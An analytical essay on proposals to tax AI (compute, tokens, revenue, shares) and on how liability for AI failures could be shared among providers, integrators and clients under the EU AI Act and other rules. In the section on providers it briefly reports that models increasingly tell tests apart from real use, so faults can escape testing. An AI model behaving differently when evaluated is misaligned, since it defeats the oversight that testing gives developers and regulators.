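*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for taxing groups ranging from chip importers to wealthy heirs. The main options for addressing job losses are taxes on computing power, tokens, revenue and automated jobs.

A compute tax applies to the chips, electricity or data centres that AI needs. Electricity is easy to meter. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas expects her bill, which would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, to raise $1.76 billion a year. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax on the computing used to train models has a less reliable base, because that base shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

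A token tax is a tax on using AI, charged on the tokens a model reads and writes. Tokens are units of text, often a word or part of one. The state can charge a fixed sum per token or a percentage of the price. A fixed sum becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A tax of ten cents per million tokens adds 1% to a price of $10 per million, but 10% to a price of $1.

A revenue tax uses figures that companies already record, though somebody has to decide how much of an office-software subscription pays for its AI assistant. A charge on automated jobs targets the harm most directly, but the tax office would need to know why each job disappeared.

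The right rate depends on what the levy is for. Gordon and Patel point out that raising money and slowing AI down conflict. A tax high enough to deter clients leaves less AI use to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to reduce that use. A 3% charge on the provider's $100,000 would raise $3,000 a year, and the insurer would not give up an agent that saves it $1.9 million to avoid that charge.

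### Who bears the $3,000?

Economists use the word incidence for who ends up poorer once prices have adjusted to a tax. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is roughly

e_s / (e_s + e_d)

Here e_s is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If e_s is 2 and e_d is 0.5, buyers bear 80% of the tax, so the integrator pays $2,400 of the $3,000 through a higher price. If the two numbers are swapped, the integrator pays $600.

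Clients that save as much as the insurer are not very sensitive to price, and they can't avoid the levy by switching if every large provider owes it. That suggests providers could pass most of it on to them. But a provider that is already selling all its computing capacity can't charge more just because it owes a levy, so its shareholders might bear most of it at first. If lower returns then led to fewer new data centres, prices would rise later.

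The integrator might have to pay its share itself until it renegotiates its fee with the insurer. The insurer could pass the cost to policyholders if its rivals faced the same increase. A cost of $3,000 spread over 100,000 policyholders is three cents each. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, expects consumers to end up paying an AI levy and calls it regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from poorer people (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026)).

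More expensive AI could protect a clerk whom the software would otherwise replace, but it could hurt one whose work the software makes more valuable. At three thousand dollars a year, neither effect would be noticeable at the insurer.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, introduced H.R. 10044 on August 6, 2026. The House referred it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

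The tax would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models like the provider's. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger:

- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed
- 3% of what it received for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

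If the integrator pays the full market price of $100,000, the first calculation, based on the value of the tokens, gives $2,000 and the second, based on revenue, gives $3,000. The provider owes the higher amount, $3,000. If the provider instead sells $200,000 worth of tokens for $100,000, the first calculation gives $4,000 and the second still gives $3,000, so it owes $4,000. The provider would compare the two totals for its whole business, and would owe the token-based amount if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue. A company with many free users might well exceed that ratio.

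In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar gave a different reason for having two measures: companies might redefine a token to lower their tax. Basing the tax on the tokens' value instead of their number already limits this, but it requires somebody to estimate a market price for tokens that a company gives away or uses itself.

The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer, the company using the model owes the tax, but only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). So an insurer running a downloaded model would owe the tax if it used the model to replace clerks, but not if it used the model to help them work faster. This rule is better targeted than the rest of the bill, but it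 gives the insurer a reason to describe every project as help for its staff.

The 2% and 3% rates apply while a measure of unemployment called U-4 is at or below 5%. U-4 includes people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think none are available. Above 5%, both rates go up as U-4 rises, whatever the cause, so a banking crisis could raise taxes on AI even if AI had put nobody out of work. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

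All the money from the levy would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training instead. A clerk who lost a job might get one of the new jobs, but would not receive a payment from the fund. With a 3% levy, it would take $2 million of AI revenue, or 20 contracts like the integrator's, to fund one job that costs $60,000 a year.

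### Rival proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from model use, although he said the tax was not in his economic interest. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as wanting the money "redistributed in some way", which leaves most of the design open.

Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges. DuckDuckGo buys AI, so it would expect to pay the surcharge itself. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg argues for collecting the money now and deciding later how to support displaced workers, because nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest. The law would reserve the fund for those workers, but a later Congress could change that law.

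Senator Brian Schatz planned a non-deductible tax on AI companies' revenue, with higher rates for larger revenues. Companies can normally deduct such a tax from their taxable profit, so at the 21% federal corporate rate, a $100 tax costs a profitable company $79. Because Schatz's tax would not be deductible, it would cost the company the full $100. The money would pay for public jobs and for retraining with a living stipend and health benefits, as Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February.

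Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a levy paid in shares instead of cash. His bill in the U.S. Congress, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require each covered company to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics.

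| Proposal | Base | Rate | Raised from the provider's $100,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives more tax | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | $3,000 at full price | Referred to House committees, August 2026 |
| Amodei | Revenue from model use | 3% | $3,000 | Suggestion |
| Weinberg | Token charges | 10% | $10,000 | Suggestion |
| Schatz | AI company revenue | Progressive, no figures announced | Unknown | Planned in February 2026, not introduced by mid-May |
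| Sanders | Ownership of large AI companies | 50% of shares | Nothing directly | Referred to a Senate committee, June 2026 |

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders's bill as S. 4825. Like H.R. 10044, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would use taxes on technology companies to support workers (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026)).

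The tax in shares probably has the clearest incidence. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who developed the idea, argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that shareholders would mainly bear it, because each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company. Taking half of the existing ownership doesn't make another million tokens more expensive to supply, so it gives the provider little reason to raise its prices.

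That holds for the first transfer of shares but not for later ones. The company would also have to give the fund one share for every new share it issued to anyone else. If investors put in $1 billion, the fund would own half of what the money bought without contributing anything. AI companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead or to invest less, and clients could eventually pay for that through higher prices.

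Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite an estimate of $7 trillion for the public stake. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value a year, which at that valuation is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. It isn't obvious where that cash would initially come from, because no payment may require the fund to sell shares, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't yet have profits to pay out as dividends.

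### $3,000 against $2.4 million

The 40 clerks lose a total of $2.4 million a year, 800 times what the 3% levy collects. The levy raises $75 per clerk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in taxing what AI costs. When a tool replaces people at a low price, the levy on it raises little money.

Weinberg chose 10% because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes, and he expects it to weaken the incentive to replace people. But the two rates apply to very different sums. Ten percent of the clerks' pay is $240,000 a year, while 10% of the provider's revenue is $10,000.

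| Possible base | Annual amount | Rate needed to raise $240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's revenue | $100,000 | 240% |
| Integrator's revenue | $500,000 | 48% |
| Insurer's gain | $1.9 million | 13% |
| Replaced clerks' former pay | $2.4 million | 10% |

The 800-to-1 ratio does not justify a levy 800 times higher. Most of the clerks' lost pay is a transfer, so $2.4 million is the wrong size for a corrective charge, and even the lost-sales model's $840,000 rests on doubtful assumptions.

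Despite this ratio, a small levy could still be useful, because every client would contribute and most might dismiss nobody. If one client in 800 replaced 40 clerks and the rest replaced none, $3,000 from each client would cover all the lost pay. If one in ten replaced 40 clerks, it would cover about 1%. The levy works like an insurance fund that has ample money while job losses are rare but runs short when they are common. To reduce the shortfall, H.R. 10044 would raise its rates along with unemployment, but an increase from 3% to 6% would only double the money.

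### Charging employers after dismissals

American states raise an employer's unemployment insurance tax after its former workers claim benefits, a practice economists call experience rating. If the 40 clerks drew $10,000 each and the state eventually recovered all of it from the insurer, the insurer would pay $400,000. The 3% levy would take 133 years to raise that much.

In practice, states often recover less, because they limit the rate and tax only part of each worker's pay. Florida has taxed only the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay at no more than 5.4%, a maximum of $378 per worker. An insurer with 100 remaining employees would owe at most $37,800 a year there, however much the fund had paid its former clerks.

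Older evidence suggests these charges affect layoffs. Robert Topel estimated in *On Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance* (1983) that about 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs occurred because employers did not bear the full cost of benefits. David Card and Phillip Levine (1994) found fewer temporary layoffs where employers bore more of the cost, especially in recessions. But an employer that lays people off temporarily expects to need them again, so a modest charge can deter it. The insurer permanently saves $60,000 a year on each clerk, so a single charge of $10,000 would hardly matter to it.

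More recently, Andrew Johnston's *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (2021) found that higher rates substantially reduced hiring by Florida employers, with no clear effect on layoffs or wages. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings about the threat of an increase, because Johnston measured what firms do after their rate has gone up. But it is a serious problem for using the system against AI job losses. The 2026 employment studies found the damage mainly among young people whom firms did not hire, and a tax that discourages hiring could make that worse.

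### South Korea's smaller tax break

In 2017 South Korea adopted a cut to its tax credit for automation equipment, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. Companies could subtract between 3% and 7% of their spending on the equipment from their tax bills, depending on their size, and the government lowered that rate by up to two percentage points. For a company investing $700,000, the change is a one-time cost of at most $14,000.

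Faivre and Cen cite an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. It was also easier to administer because the government only had to change the rate of an existing credit, without defining a robot or finding out who had lost a job. But the credit was for equipment that companies bought. The insurer rents its agent for $500,000 a year, so a similar change wouldn't affect that fee.

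### Taxing harmless uses

The most common complaint about a token or revenue tax is that companies owe it whether or not they cut jobs. An insurer that kept all 60 clerks would owe the same $3,000 as one that cut 40. Casar replies that as companies use more AI, the tax raises more money for new jobs. This is a reasonable defence of the levy as a source of funds, but not as a way to discourage companies from replacing people, since they owe the same either way.

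Economists also worry about taxing one business's purchases from another. Cato Institute (2026) warns that taxes on AI inputs build up as products pass along the supply chain. If both vendors faced a 3% revenue tax, the provider would owe $3,000 on its $100,000 and the integrator $15,000 on its $500,000. The total would be $18,000, because the $100,000 the integrator pays the provider would be taxed twice. A provider that sold the same agent directly for $500,000 would owe $15,000, so the tax would favour large companies that do everything themselves over small integrators.

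In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would avoid this by taxing final users and exempting sales between businesses. But the insurer is a business, so its agent would be exempt, along with most of the AI that employers buy to replace staff. A person who pays for a chatbot to plan a holiday would be taxed. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed the reverse, a token tax on large companies' use of AI that exempted consumers. Exempting businesses makes sense if the aim is to raise money with little damage to the economy, but not if it is to charge employers for replacing workers.

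### Relocation and measurement

Companies can avoid a tax on data centres by building them elsewhere. Leddy reports that Tax Foundation writers raised this objection to proposals that would end a tax break for American data centres, since the proposals don't cover investment abroad. The objection applies less to a tax on sales. If the United States taxed AI use by American customers, a provider could not avoid the tax by moving its servers to Canada. Paper Notes' *Token Taxes* describes a proposal to collect the tax where customers use the tokens, as value-added taxes do with other goods. Foreign sellers would still need to register and pay, and a client could avoid buying tokens by downloading an open-weight model.

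Tokens are harder to measure than money. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who heads the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that it is difficult to say what counts as one token. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and many generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. A provider could under-report those hidden tokens, so the proposal that Paper Notes describes includes audits that start with cheap outside checks and proceed to inspections of the provider's own systems if necessary. A levy on a percentage of revenue avoids most of this work, and for paid services it raises the same sort of money from the same companies.

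### Taxing labour and capital more evenly

Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital (profits, dividends and gains on shares) than create a special tax on AI. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes encourage companies to automate too much. They estimated the effective tax rate at above 25% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts. On that view, the government should stop subsidising automation through the tax code before it adds a tax to discourage it.

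The insurer example gives this approach some support. If the insurer keeps its $1.9 million annual gain as taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax collects $399,000, or 133 times what the 3% levy would. Each extra percentage point of corporate tax would raise another $19,000. A tax on profits also charges the insurer for what it gains from the agent and takes nothing from a client whose AI project fails.

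Casar objects that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. Competition may also force the insurer to pass its savings to policyholders, leaving no extra profit to tax. The law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend told Bloomberg Government that corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinationals, and Holtz-Eakin said in the same article that Congress won't raise taxes on capital gains. A value-added tax would catch some of the savings when people spent them, but it would be unpopular in the United States.

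People who favour even treatment don't agree on what it means, either. Companies can currently deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment immediately. The Tax Foundation would keep this rule because it wants the tax system to treat different investments alike. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, another think tank, compares investment with wages, on which employers also owe payroll tax, and wants to change the deduction rules so that the two are taxed roughly equally.

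Even a neutral tax system would not have saved the 40 jobs, because the agent costs the insurer $12,500 a year for each clerk it replaces, compared with $60,000 in pay before any payroll tax. Neutral taxes would matter more to an employer if the software and the worker cost about the same. How the government uses the revenue matters more to the clerks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that in October Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. The clerks would qualify for the extra weeks only if enough other people lost their jobs at about the same time.

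## Which rules would suit a provider whose model can be used for anything?

To tax a provider, the state mainly has to find out what it earned. Making it pay for failures is harder, because somebody has to decide which ones it should have prevented. Timberline knew that contractors would use its software to prepare bids, so it could guess what a wrong total might cost them. A provider that sells the same model to insurers, hospitals and video game studios has more trouble predicting the consequences of a failure.

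### What makes a provider different

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, and each use has its own dangers. Providers can test general abilities such as reasoning, but the results are often a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a provider may miss a dangerous fault before release.

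A single fault can also affect thousands of clients at once. CrowdStrike's update did, and the fault was obvious because it crashed 8.5 million computers. A model that misreads a common policy clause might refuse valid claims for months before anyone noticed. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg use this to argue for duties on the provider, since one company can fix a fault at its source more cheaply than a thousand clients can work around it. But the number of clients affected also makes liability dangerous for the provider. In the earlier example, one fault that hit all 1,000 customers would cost $3 billion, or 30 years of the provider's revenue.

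Clients can also customise what they buy by writing instructions for the model, connecting it to their own documents, fine-tuning it, or using its answers to train a smaller model. Hacker and Holweg therefore treat every output as the joint work of the provider and whoever customised the model.

Some providers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. Anyone can then download and run the model. The provider may earn nothing from these users, doesn't know who they are, and can't correct or withdraw their copies.

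### What the EU AI Act requires of a provider

The EU AI Act regulates this chain mainly by making companies share information with each other. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, size, technical requirements and types of training data.

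That list does not include error rates. The provider must record its test results, but the Act requires it to share them only with authorities that request them. An integrator could therefore learn how many parameters a model has without learning how often it misreads handwritten claims. The general duty to explain limitations might require the provider to disclose some of this.

Providers don't have to prepare these documents if they publish the model's weights and let anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of those models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

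### When a client becomes a provider

A client that fine-tunes a model rarely takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. If that computing cost $90 million, the client would have to spend more than $30 million at the same prices to cross the threshold. Even then, it would only have to document its own changes. The law firm Freshfields explains that a client that can't estimate the original amount of computing can use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

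Computing power is easy to measure, but a change that uses little of it can still be dangerous. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on hate speech. They would combine the computing threshold with an assessment of the risks the change adds. A company that became a provider under this test would also count as a manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules. Small companies would get simpler paperwork but the same liability.

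For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, a different test applies. The Act also uses the word "provider" for the maker of a finished AI system, so a client can end up with an integrator's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways this can happen:

- The client puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies one.
- It puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

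Hacker and Holweg think a personnel department would meet the last test by running a few candidates through ChatGPT, even if a person checked the results.

The original supplier must then disclose known failures and give the client access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the client to meet all the duties without that help.

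Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will give the system's maker. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that an integrator that gets its model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's provider. The duty applies even to open general-purpose models, and it's hard to see how a provider could sign an agreement with someone who downloaded its model anonymously.

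The high-risk rules probably would not apply to the insurer's agent. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not decisions about claims for damaged roofs.

### Which duties applied by December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates.

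| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | August 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |

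*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information. It has also opened a channel where companies that build on a model can report problems, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

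These duties may prevent some losses, but they don't compensate anyone. If the Commission fined the provider for poor documentation, the insurer would receive none of the money. The Act doesn't override the liability caps in the insurer's or integrator's contracts either. Compensation would need a separate rule, and five possible ones follow.

### Minimum contract terms

A legislature could give every client rights that a contract can't remove. It could require providers to give notice before retiring a model, disclose serious faults they know about, and bear full liability if they conceal them. These rules would suit a general-purpose provider because it can comply without knowing what each client does. Small clients would benefit most, since they can't negotiate these terms.

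The AI Act takes a weaker approach. The AI Office may publish model contract terms for suppliers to high-risk systems, but nobody has to use them. England's 1875 law on tenant farmers' improvements was also optional.

A minimum liability cap is harder to design. If every vendor had to accept liability of up to four years' fees, the integrator's cap would be $2 million, enough to make testing worthwhile. The provider's cap would be $400,000 per customer, but a fault that affected all 1,000 customers could cost it $400 million, four times its annual revenue. The law could limit a provider's total liability for one fault, or apply the minimum only to integrators. The second option would leave a small integrator with a large liability to its client and almost no claim against the provider.

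Minimum terms do little for users of open models. A licence may count as a contract, but a cap can't be based on fees if the provider receives none.

### Liability that follows control

Another approach makes the provider liable for more of the loss when it has more control over the use. Reed and colleagues would consider each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the client primarily responsible. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses similar principles but adds benefit, so a company that profits more from the AI would have greater duties.

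Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model and testing it separately to find where a fault came from. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refused 300 claims. An expert gives the same files to the original model with plain instructions, and it gets 200 wrong. A court might then hold the provider responsible for two-thirds of the loss, or $2 million.

The choice of test affects who pays. If the original model does well on standard tests, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to blame the customisation. But Wang and colleagues warn that such tests often don't resemble real work. A model could pass them and still misread insurance claims, and the integrator would then pay for a weakness it hadn't caused. Testing on the real claim files avoids this, but somebody has to preserve the old model and run each file several times because the model's answers vary.

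One investigation of a shared fault could help thousands of clients prove their claims, but the provider would then owe each of them $2 million. Liability based on control would therefore also need a ceiling and a way to avoid rewarding providers for not monitoring. Providers of open models would owe little under this rule because they give up control when they publish the weights.

### Liability that depends on checking

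The provider or integrator could instead pay only if the client had checked the AI's work, as in De Chiara's compromise. This rule suits the integrator better than the provider, because the right check depends on the job and a provider can't write a checking procedure for every use of its model.

Checking is also relatively more expensive for small clients. Suppose 1% of an agent's refusals are wrong, and a client wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. A company with 10,000 refusals a year has to review about 300, or 3%, while a company with 500 has to review about 225, or 45%. At $10 a review, the larger company would pay about $3,000 and the smaller one about $2,250. If the smaller company skipped the reviews, it would lose its protection.

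Small clients could share the work of finding faults if they used the same agent. If 100 of them each had an independent 5% chance of noticing a shared fault, the chance that at least one would notice it is over 99%. The integrator would then need a duty to warn the others.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability is worth little if the integrator can't pay, and in the example it has only $1 million in assets. A law could require it to carry insurance for the full $3 million, much as drivers must insure against injuring other people.

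Insurance could also encourage testing. Without tests, the expected payout is $300,000 a year. If the insurer adds 30% for its own costs and profit, it charges $390,000. Spending $60,000 a year on testing reduces the chance of a failure from 10% to 6%, which lowers the premium to $234,000. After paying for the tests, the integrator is $96,000 a year better off, provided the insurer can tell whether the integrator ran them.

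Whether this would leave the client better off is less clear.

| Cost per year | Cap of $500,000, no insurance | Full insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $0 | $60,000 |
| Integrator's expected payment or premium | $50,000 | $234,000 |
| Client's expected unrecovered loss | $250,000 | $0 |
| Total | $300,000 | $294,000 |

If the integrator passed on all of its extra costs, its fee would rise from $500,000 to $744,000, and the client would be only $6,000 a year better off, because the insurance company's $54,000 margin would use up nearly all the benefit of testing. That gain seems too small to justify forcing a large insurer to buy cover it could do without. The case for compulsory cover is stronger for harm to outsiders, who didn't choose an integrator with few assets.

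Shared faults are a bigger problem. An insurance company that covered 1,000 such integrators would collect $234 million a year in premiums, but one fault in the underlying model could cost it $3 billion. It would probably limit how many customers it covered on any one model, or exclude shared faults. Insurers have already begun excluding AI losses from other policies. If nobody sold the required cover, the law would in effect ban small integrators from the market, while a company like Google might be allowed to cover losses with its own money.

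It also makes more sense to require insurance for a particular use than for a model, because nobody can say how much cover a provider needs for uses it hasn't thought of. The company that uses an open model could buy the policy.

### A shared fund, on the nuclear model

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when investors feared unlimited liability for a reactor accident. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what each plant's owner could owe and created a system for paying the public's claims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025.

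| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurance for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

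The average premium for the first layer is about $1.1 million a year at a site with one reactor. The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as a form of industry self-insurance. If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, the first layer would cover $500 million, and the owners would then pay about $26 million per reactor.

The scheme worked for a moderate accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurance companies quickly paid evacuated families' living expenses, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, less than the $140 million the first layer held at the time, so other owners didn't have to contribute.

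A similar fund for AI could pay outsiders after a disaster, even if the vendor was bankrupt or the model was one that somebody had downloaded for free. But AI losses would be harder to pool for several reasons:

- **Few large providers could contribute.** If five companies shared the $2.5 billion above the first layer, each would owe $500 million.
- **They might fail together.** An accident at one reactor usually leaves the other owners able to pay. Providers that train their models on similar data may have similar faults.
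- **It is hard to say when an accident has happened.** A thousand wrong refusals spread over a year look like ordinary business until somebody compares them.
- **Fair contributions are difficult to set.** Reactors owe equal shares, but AI providers differ enormously in size, and a popular open model may earn nothing.

The fund would also need to exclude everyday errors, which cost the invented provider's customers about $300 million a year. If other providers had to pay for these, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. A fund that paid only for large harms to outsiders would avoid most of this subsidy, but it would give the insurer nothing towards its $3 million.

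Providers might welcome a fund if it came with a limit on their liability, as the Price-Anderson Act did. Victims or taxpayers would then bear any harm above that limit.

### How the rules compare

Transition, risk and staffing costs would end up in different places under each rule.

| Rule | Who pays transition costs | Who pays risk costs | Who pays staffing costs | What behaviour changes | What goes uncovered |
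|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present allocation | Client | Mostly the client, and outsiders who can't claim | Workers | None | Most losses above a year's fees |
| Minimum contract terms | Client, less any credit for early retirement of a model | Vendor up to the minimum cap, then client | Workers | Vendors disclose faults and give longer notice | Losses above the cap; most open models |
| Liability that follows control | Client | Whoever controlled the cause | Workers | Providers fix faults in the original model | Faults nobody can trace; vendors that can't pay |
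| Liability that depends on checking | Client, including the cost of checks | Vendor if the client checked, otherwise client | Workers | Clients check more and vendors test more | Clients that can't afford to check |
| Compulsory insurance | Client | Insurance company, with premiums passed on in the price | Workers | Vendors test to reduce premiums | Excluded losses and those above the policy limit |
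| Shared fund | Client | Client for ordinary errors; all providers for disasters | Workers | Providers press one another to be careful | Everyday errors and harm above the fund's limit |

None of these rules would help the 40 clerks, because they lose their jobs when the agent works as intended. The insurer would still, rightly, pay for most of the $700,000 redesign.

Small integrators face the most risk because they could owe more to their clients without being able to recover it from providers, and they have less money for lawyers and insurance. The EU's changes in July 2026 give companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but simpler paperwork wouldn't protect an integrator from a $2 million claim.

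Making providers pay could also push clients towards open models. Suppose a new rule raised the provider's price from $100,000 to $300,000 a year. The integrator might download an open model instead and pay only for the computing. The insurer would face much the same risk, with no provider to claim against. Making publishers of open models liable too would remove open models' advantage, but many publishers would probably stop releasing them, and small companies would lose a cheap alternative to the large providers.

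### The case for changing nothing

The insurer can afford its own losses. It gains $1.9 million a year from the agent, and the expected loss from wrongful refusals is $300,000. If it paid all of that, it would still be $1.6 million a year ahead. Most rules that moved the loss to a vendor would also raise the vendor's price, so the insurer would pay for much of its protection anyway.

New duties may also discourage suppliers. Schnurr warns that companies could refuse to supply high-risk systems if they think their duties to share information are uncertain or excessive, which could delay useful products in areas such as medicine. His paper had support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in lighter duties. But the EU's delays suggest that such rules are hard to put into practice. A compensation scheme would involve more money than information-sharing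 rules, and probably more disputes.

Wang and colleagues offer another reason not to regulate the provider. Rules for a general-purpose model tend to rely on features such as its size, which don't show where harm will occur. Wang and colleagues would instead regulate particular uses and the whole chain of events that leads to harm. Insurance regulators can already act against an insurer that refuses valid claims, whichever model it uses, and employment law already covers biased hiring.

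These arguments work best for a client that knows how often the agent fails and can choose a different agent. They are weaker when a vendor hides a fault, because the client can't allow for a risk it doesn't know about. They also do little to address the losses of a policyholder who accepted a wrongful refusal and borrowed money to mend the roof, since that person gets none of the $1.6 million.
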